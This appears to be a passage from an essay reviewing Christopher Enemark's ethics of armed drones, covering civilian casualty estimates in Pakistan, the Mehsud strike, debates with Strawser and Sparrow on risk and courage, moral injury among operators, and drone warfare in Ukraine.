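The US government reported far fewer civilian deaths. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, once said that there had not been "a single collateral death". In 2016 the government estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants over seven years. Common Dreams (2016), a news site, compares this with the Bureau's estimate of 256 civilians killed in Pakistan alone over the same period. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since Enemark notes that it is unclear whom the government counted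 as a combatant.

The last reported American strike in Pakistan was on 4 July 2018, according to New America's *Pakistan Set to Mark One Year with No U.S. Drone Strikes* (2019). The encyclopedia article *American drone strikes in Pakistan* gives three totals for civilian deaths over the whole campaign: 158 from the *Long War Journal*, 245 to 303 from New America, and 424 to 969 from the Bureau.

The lowest of these is hard to believe, because if the leaked document is right, at least 147 civilians had died by the end of 2009, before the year with the most strikes. New America's total is also odd, because it is slightly below the range Bergen and Tiedemann published for the same organisation nine years before the strikes ended. Someone must have reclassified many of the dead. The Bureau's range, which starts at several hundred civilians, looks like the best guide, since its researchers added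 fieldwork, court filings and survivors' testimony to the news reports.

Even an exact count of the dead would not show whether the strikes were proportionate, because proportionality in the conduct of war depends on what the attacker expected from each attack. Killing one civilian to hit a teenage recruit may be excessive, while killing four to stop a massacre may be acceptable. Bergen and Tiedemann found only about 20 leaders among the 750 to 1,000 dead.

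### The strike on Baitullah Mehsud

Enemark opens with the CIA strike that killed Mehsud, which is one of the best-documented of the campaign, though important facts about it are still missing. By his account, it was the last of 15 strikes aimed at Mehsud, and it killed 11 other people. He warns that the details come from anonymous officials through the press.

The Bureau's log records two to 12 deaths, including one to four civilians. In its first summary, the CIA mentioned only two deaths and said the building was still standing. Bergen and Tiedemann name three people: Mehsud, one of his wives and her father. Other reports add his mother-in-law, an uncle and seven bodyguards.

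Pakistan had a fairly clear just cause against Baitullah Mehsud. He led an alliance of 13 Islamist groups, according to Gregory's *Dirty dancing* (2016). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's profile *Baitullah Mehsud* estimates his forces at 12,000 Pakistani and 4,000 foreign fighters and lists the attacks that officials blamed on him, including the 2008 bombing of the Marriott Hotel in Islamabad. America's own claim to self-defence is less certain. Mehsud had sheltered al-Qaeda members and threatened to attack Washington, but according to one report he kept his own men out of Afghanistan. If the United States was defending Pakistan, the terms of Pakistan's consent, which were secret, matter.

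Obama personally approved the strike on Mehsud, so it had authority at the highest level of the executive. There is also a good case that it was a last resort, since arresting him was hardly feasible. His men had captured more than 200 Pakistani soldiers in a single ambush in 2007, and his 2005 ceasefire with the government had broken down within months.

Mehsud was a legitimate target under the rules of war because he led an armed group, but his wife was not. An official who saw the CIA's video told the *New Yorker* that Mehsud was "clearly visible with his wife", and the *New York Times* reported that Obama approved the strike knowing that civilians might be present. The principle of discrimination does not forbid attacking a fighter when the attacker expects a civilian to die too, so her death has to be judged under the principle of proportionality. Many people who accept the rules of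 war would allow up to four civilian deaths to kill a man who commanded 16,000 fighters.

The earlier attempts make this much harder to accept. *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* notes that nobody knows how many people, if any, died in the previous 14. The worst strike that may have been one of them took place on 23 June 2009. According to the journalist Joby Warrick, whose account the Bureau cites, the CIA planned to kill one of Mehsud's commanders and then strike Mehsud at the man's funeral. As many as 5,000 people attended. The missiles killed between 60 and 83 of them, including 18 to 50 civilians, and Mehsud either escaped or had never been there. Daily Kos (2009), summarising Jane Mayer's reporting for the *New Yorker*, puts the number of other people killed in 16 attempts on Mehsud at more than 300.

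Proportionality depends on what the attackers could expect before each strike, so it would be unfair to count all these deaths against the final one. But those expectations should have included the chance of failure. If each attempt had a one-in-15 chance of killing Mehsud and was likely to kill three civilians, killing him would take an average of 15 strikes and kill 45 civilians. Some of the failed strikes killed other militants, which counts as a benefit. Only the CIA knows what chance of success it assumed before each strike.

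The benefit of a successful strike is also uncertain. Mehsud's death removed a capable enemy of Pakistan, but the Pakistani Taliban soon replaced him with his cousin Hakimullah.

### Better than what?

The best defence of the strikes separates two questions that critics often treat as one: whether the United States should kill a certain person, and whether a drone is the right weapon. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni makes this distinction in *The Great Drone Debate*, from the Pakistani research centre CRSS. He argues that if the killing is justified, a drone is the best choice because it does not put the attacker's soldiers at risk and can wait for hours until the target is alone. He cites Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who granted that better surveillance could help attackers reduce civilian casualties.

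Etzioni also describes several layers of review. Military lawyers examine proposed targets, the most sensitive decisions go to the president, and Senate staff watch footage of the previous month's strikes. But he admits that the public knows much more about the military's rules than about those of the CIA, which ran most of the strikes in Pakistan.

There is also some evidence that the strikes helped militarily. Bergen and Tiedemann report that al-Qaeda released almost 100 propaganda tapes in 2007 but only about half as many in 2008, when the strikes increased, which suggests that its leaders were preoccupied with survival. By October 2009 it had already released another 60. Western police had found few serious plots linked to the tribal areas since the summer of 2008. One exception was Najibullah Zazi's plan to attack the United States, which might have been the deadliest since 2001.

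Enemark replied to this defence in 2023 that "better" needs a comparison. Drones are better than bombers only if the government would otherwise have sent bombers. If it would have done nothing, the strikes have to be justified on their own merits. This is a problem for anyone who defends drones as both more humane and easier to use, because strikes that happen only because drones are easy to use do not replace worse bombing raids.

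## Reviewers, critics and Enemark's later revisions

Full reviews of Enemark's book are scarce. Routledge's page for *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* quotes Michelle Jones, who finds it useful for students and practitioners and accessible to people without a military or technical background. Publishers choose favourable quotations, and Jones was at Aberystwyth, where Enemark also worked, so her praise is weak evidence of how other scholars received the argument.

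The book's influence is easier to see in later writing on drones. Drone Wars' *Book Review* of Jai Galliott's *Military Robots* (2015) calls Enemark's book a key work and describes Galliott's as in many ways an extended dialogue with Enemark and with *Killing by Remote Control* (2013), a collection that the American philosopher Bradley Strawser edited. Strawser's disagreement with Enemark is the most basic, because he thinks operators' safety is a reason to use drones.

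### Must soldiers run risks?

In his 2010 article "Moral Predators", Strawser argues for a *duty* to employ uninhabited aircraft. He holds that it is wrong to order people to risk death when they could achieve the same justified aim without the risk. If a bomb-disposal team has a robot that can defuse a device, its commander should not send a soldier to do it by hand. Likewise, if a strike is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a piloted aircraft, sending a pilot puts that person in danger unnecessarily.

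This argument starts from the premise that the strike is already justified. Enemark asked what gives the killer permission to kill, and answered that warriors earn it by being prepared to die. Strawser therefore cannot refute him just by calling the pilot's risk unnecessary, since on Enemark's view the risk has a purpose. But if killing the person on the ground is wrong, endangering a pilot as well makes things worse.

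This disagreement stems partly from a dispute about whether war has a morality of its own. Jeff McMahan thinks it does not, and that the morality of any violent encounter depends on who is in the right. In his 2023 book, *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark illustrates this view with a police officer who comes upon a mugging. The officer may use force because the robber is in the wrong, whether or not the officer is in danger. If war works the same way, an operator with a just cause needs no special licence, and Strawser's duty follows easily. Enemark replies that each side in a war tends to claim that it alone is in the right, and that there is rarely time to settle the matter during the fighting. That is a good reason to give soldiers on both sides the same rules, but not to make those rules depend on personal danger.

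Strawser also thinks that operators should be "more capable, not less, of behaving justly" because they do not have to defend themselves. The case of the British crew that watched a farmer work for an hour and did not fire supports his view.

Enemark accepted much of this in 2023. He had earlier counted operators' safety against their right to kill, but he now argued that if safe operators can take more care, they should meet a higher standard of restraint than other combatants. He would rule out strikes on people who raise money for an armed group but never take up arms, even though this might make the enemy harder to defeat. E-International Relations' *Author profile* lists an article from November 2023 in which he argues that principles beyond the law could help reduce the injustices that drones cause.

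### Does courage need bodily danger?

In *War without virtue?*, Sparrow wrote that the operators of remote weapons have "no need for courage and no opportunity to develop or exercise it". Jesse Kirkpatrick disagreed in a 2015 article, "Drones and the Martial Virtue Courage". According to Sparrow's *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare* (2015), Kirkpatrick thinks critics of drones concentrate too much on bodily injury and forget the other things people need courage to face. Operators may risk psychological harm, and may also risk a career, a reputation or a relationship by doing what is right.

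Sparrow now conceded that operators need courage and have opportunities to show it, but he doubted that much of it is *martial* courage, the kind that marks out a fighter. Medics, chaplains and military psychologists also suffer from what they see at work, but people do not usually call them warriors for it. Moreover, the enemy does not inflict the operator's psychological injuries.

Sparrow thought that an operator on a heavily guarded American base was arguably safer than an ordinary citizen. He accepted that some other long-range weapons, such as stealth bombers, may be about as safe to use, but concluded that their crews, like drone operators, need little physical courage. This is a problem for Enemark, who had used the dangers of flying to distinguish bomber crews from drone operators.

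Kirkpatrick also argues that it takes moral courage to kill someone, and points to operators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as evidence. Sparrow answers that an act can traumatise people even if it did not trouble them at the time, perhaps partly because they remember having felt nothing. Still, he accepts that some operators kill reluctantly and need moral courage to do it. He grants that this courage is arguably martial, since doctors and aid workers may have to let people die but do not have to kill them.

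Refusing to kill can take courage too. In 2011, members of an American military drone unit reportedly refused to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and suspected terrorist in Yemen, because they thought it illegal to kill an American without trial. The unit's commander lost his post, and the CIA took over the mission. Enemark takes the story from Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine Corps officer who admired the refusal. The story supports Kirkpatrick's claim that operating drones can call for courage. But it also illustrates a paradox that Sparrow noticed. If operators are bravest when they refuse to kill, the bravest people may be those who leave the armed forces or never join.

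Sparrow recalls that when US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators, it was to rank above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. After an outcry, the Pentagon cancelled the medal in April 2013. The episode fits Bröckling's doubt that drones end the need for heroes. The Pentagon tried to honour people in no bodily danger as heroes, and much of the public and some of the military would not accept them. Bodily danger evidently still affects whom people honour. Whether it affects who may kill is a separate question, since someone can have every right to carry out a killing and still deserve no medal for it.

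A London School of Economics blog post questions any attempt to find heroism in the operator's mind. It argues that "physical wounds have been converted into psychic ones" to make an essentially cowardly act seem human. This is a fair warning about armed forces that want their drone programmes to look honourable. But psychological wounds can be real even when they help a government's image, and Enemark uses them to argue for fewer strikes.

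### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting harm to people who judge that they have betrayed their own deeply held moral standards. The term comes from *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994), by the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, which appeared online in 2017, Enemark applied it to drone operators. He still thought they killed without physical risk, but no longer thought they were free of all risk. He wanted to explain why the danger of moral injury might exist and did not try to measure it.

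Part of the danger comes from the camera. Before a targeted killing, operators may watch a man for days as he drinks tea, shops for cigarettes and does his laundry. Afterwards they may have to identify parts of his body. Galliott had argued in *Military Robots* that killing becomes "extremely easy" at such a distance, extending Dave Grossman's theory that people find it easier to kill the further they are from the victim. Grossman's example was the bomber crews of the Second World War, who could bring themselves to kill civilians because they flew so high above them. Enemark answers that distance helped those crews only because it hid the victims, whereas a drone's camera shows them in detail.

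He is right that Grossman's theory does not simply apply to drones, but seeing people clearly does not guarantee sympathy for them. Enemark himself reports that some operators called the children on their screens "terrorists in training". Michael Haas, a former American airman, said they felt compelled to dehumanize the children.

The operator's daily routine may add to the strain. Soldiers abroad live for months among people who do the same work and can talk about it. An operator at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada may kill someone during a shift, drive home to a family in the Las Vegas suburbs, where killing is unthinkable, and go back to work the next day.

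The operator's own safety matters as well. Brandon Bryant, an American sensor operator from 2007 to 2011, helped track five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan. His crew waited until the men were asleep and then killed them. Bryant later called the killing "cowardly murder" and said his trouble was more moral injury than PTSD.

Enemark cites the best-known figures, from a study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 per cent, or about 47 people, had symptoms of PTSD. The rate among military personnel returning from deployment was 10 to 18 per cent. The lower rate among drone operators does not necessarily count against Enemark, because PTSD, as he uses the term, comes from fear for one's own life, and people in a guarded building in Nevada have little cause for that. Moral injury comes from guilt and shame about harming others, so an operator could suffer it without any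 symptoms of PTSD.

So the study does not show that moral injury is rare, but Enemark has no figures showing that it is common. Secrecy keeps most researchers away from serving operators. The few former operators who speak in public are mostly critical of the work, and Enemark accepts that they may not be typical. In 2020, a British group of medical experts named moral injury as a possible risk for operators and recommended further study.

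Even if moral injury is common, it cannot restore the mutual risk that Enemark thinks war requires. The person on the ground does not inflict it, and an operator who feels guilty has no better right to kill than one who does not. Bryant seems to have felt guilty partly because he believed that a decent soldier does not kill people who cannot fight back. If Strawser had persuaded him otherwise, he might have felt less guilt. Using his distress as evidence that Enemark's ideal is correct therefore risks circularity, though it does show that some operators share that ideal.

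Moral injury matters more for policy because governments use drones largely to protect their own people, so harm to operators weakens the case for using them. In 2017 Enemark suggested, as one possible restriction, forbidding operators to kill unless friendly ground forces needed immediate defence.

By 2023 Enemark had qualified his position, arguing that governments should not try to remove the risk of moral injury altogether, because the fear of doing wrong can make a conscientious operator hold fire. He wanted operators to have discretion and their employers to value moral courage. This leaves operators exposed to harm for the benefit of strangers, but removing the risk could be worse. Enemark describes firing squads in which one rifle, chosen at random, holds a dummy round so that no marksman can be sure of having killed the prisoner. A government that found a similar way to reassure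 drone operators would probably find it easier to order strikes.

### From mutual risk to vicarious risk

Neil Renic offers a way to keep part of Enemark's original argument without requiring every killer to be in danger. In *Asymmetric Killing* (2020), he compares drone strikes with sniping and with bombing from piloted aircraft, both of which caused moral alarm because their victims had so little chance of hitting back. He thinks the American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were different in kind because, with no significant American force on the ground, the danger was one-sided across the whole conflict. Like Kaempf, he sees the complete one-sidedness of a campaign as the deeper problem.

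Enemark continued to focus on the individual strike. In *Moralities of Drone Violence* he keeps his 2014 view that war requires mutual risk but not reciprocal threats, because the danger need not come from the enemy. He adds that a physically safe drone operator can experience risk "vicariously". This requires people in danger on the ground, whether soldiers or local civilians, with whom the operator can sympathise. The operator's violence must also relieve an immediate danger to others.

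An operator in Nevada is therefore taking part in warfare when firing at gunmen who are ambushing an infantry patrol, but not when killing a suspected terrorist far from any fighting. Counting the first case as warfare removes an awkward consequence of the earlier argument.

In his revised theory, Enemark also says more about killings that are not warfare. He had earlier found that distant targeted killings fitted neither the rules of war nor those of policing. He now says that the right to life is paramount outside war, so strikes judged not to be war face stricter limits than before. He describes some of these strikes as "administrative execution", in which officials punish people without a trial.

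But the word "vicarious" adds little. Suppose two operators help to save the same patrol, one desperately worried about the soldiers and the other indifferent to them. It would be strange to say that only the first is at war. If both are, it is because they are protecting people in danger, and their sympathy is irrelevant.

Enemark insists that we should decide what kind of violence we are looking at before we judge whether it is right, and he warns against putting value judgements into definitions. Yet his requirement that a strike relieve an immediate danger looks very much like a value judgement, because protecting people, though an excellent reason to use force, is a moral one. The requirement also fails to separate war from policing, since a police drone that shot a gunman to save hostages would meet both of his conditions. To separate them, he has to rely on his other requirement, that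 war is a struggle between political communities.

The test also gives odd results within a war. Suppose American troops are fighting in a valley while a drone, flown from Nevada, bombs a barracks 200 miles away where enemy recruits are training. The recruits are not an immediate danger to anyone, so the strike seems not to count as warfare, although it would if a pilot flew over and dropped the same bomb. Renic's approach handles this case better, because American soldiers are at risk elsewhere in the same conflict. But one difficulty with his approach is deciding how many soldiers must be at risk before a campaign stops being one-sided.

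The killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani shows how hard Enemark's test would be to apply. In January 2020 an American Reaper fired two missiles at his vehicle near Baghdad airport. As Enemark recounts, the Defense Department said Soleimani was developing plans to attack Americans. The Defense Secretary, Mark Esper, admitted he had seen no specific evidence of a threat to American embassies, while President Trump said it didn't really matter because of Soleimani's "horrible past". Only people with access to the intelligence could judge whether the strike relieved an immediate danger. Under Enemark's test, whether the strike was warfare at all would depend on that secret information, which gives a government a strong reason to stretch the word "immediate".

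### Operators under fire

Enemark's original argument suited the American way of using drones better than drones in general. In 2016, Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from modified commercial drones. By the time Enemark finished his 2023 book, fourteen states had carried out drone strikes, and Ukraine was using small drones with small bombs against the Russian invasion. He recognised that operators of short-range drones were more likely to come under attack, and that in a war between well-armed states even distant bases might not be safe. Sparrow had made a similar point in 2015, adding that even the janitors at an air base would need courage if missiles were falling on it.

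In Ukraine, each side hunts the other's drone operators near the front. Sparrow's remark about janitors does not apply to these operators, because the enemy targets them specifically. They are in a contest with the enemy and need physical courage to do their work. Neither of Enemark's early conclusions holds for them, since the killing they do is part of a war and they can be warriors in the traditional sense.

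Many of the drones in Ukraine are one-way weapons that explode when they hit the target. Enemark leaves these "kamikaze drones" out of his definition because they are not reusable. That is reasonable in a book mainly about aircraft like the Reaper, but it separates two kinds of attack that one person might carry out on the same day. An operator could drop a grenade from a reusable drone in the morning and steer an explosive one into a truck in the afternoon. The operator would face much the same danger and have much the same view of the people about to die in both attacks.

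Danger can also make operators less patient, which the warrior ideal tends to obscure. Strawser's patient operator can watch a suspect for an hour because nobody is shooting at the ground station. A crew that expects an attack has good reason to fire quickly and move. Operators near the Ukrainian front run the risks that Enemark found missing in Nevada, but civilians under their drones may be less safe as a result.
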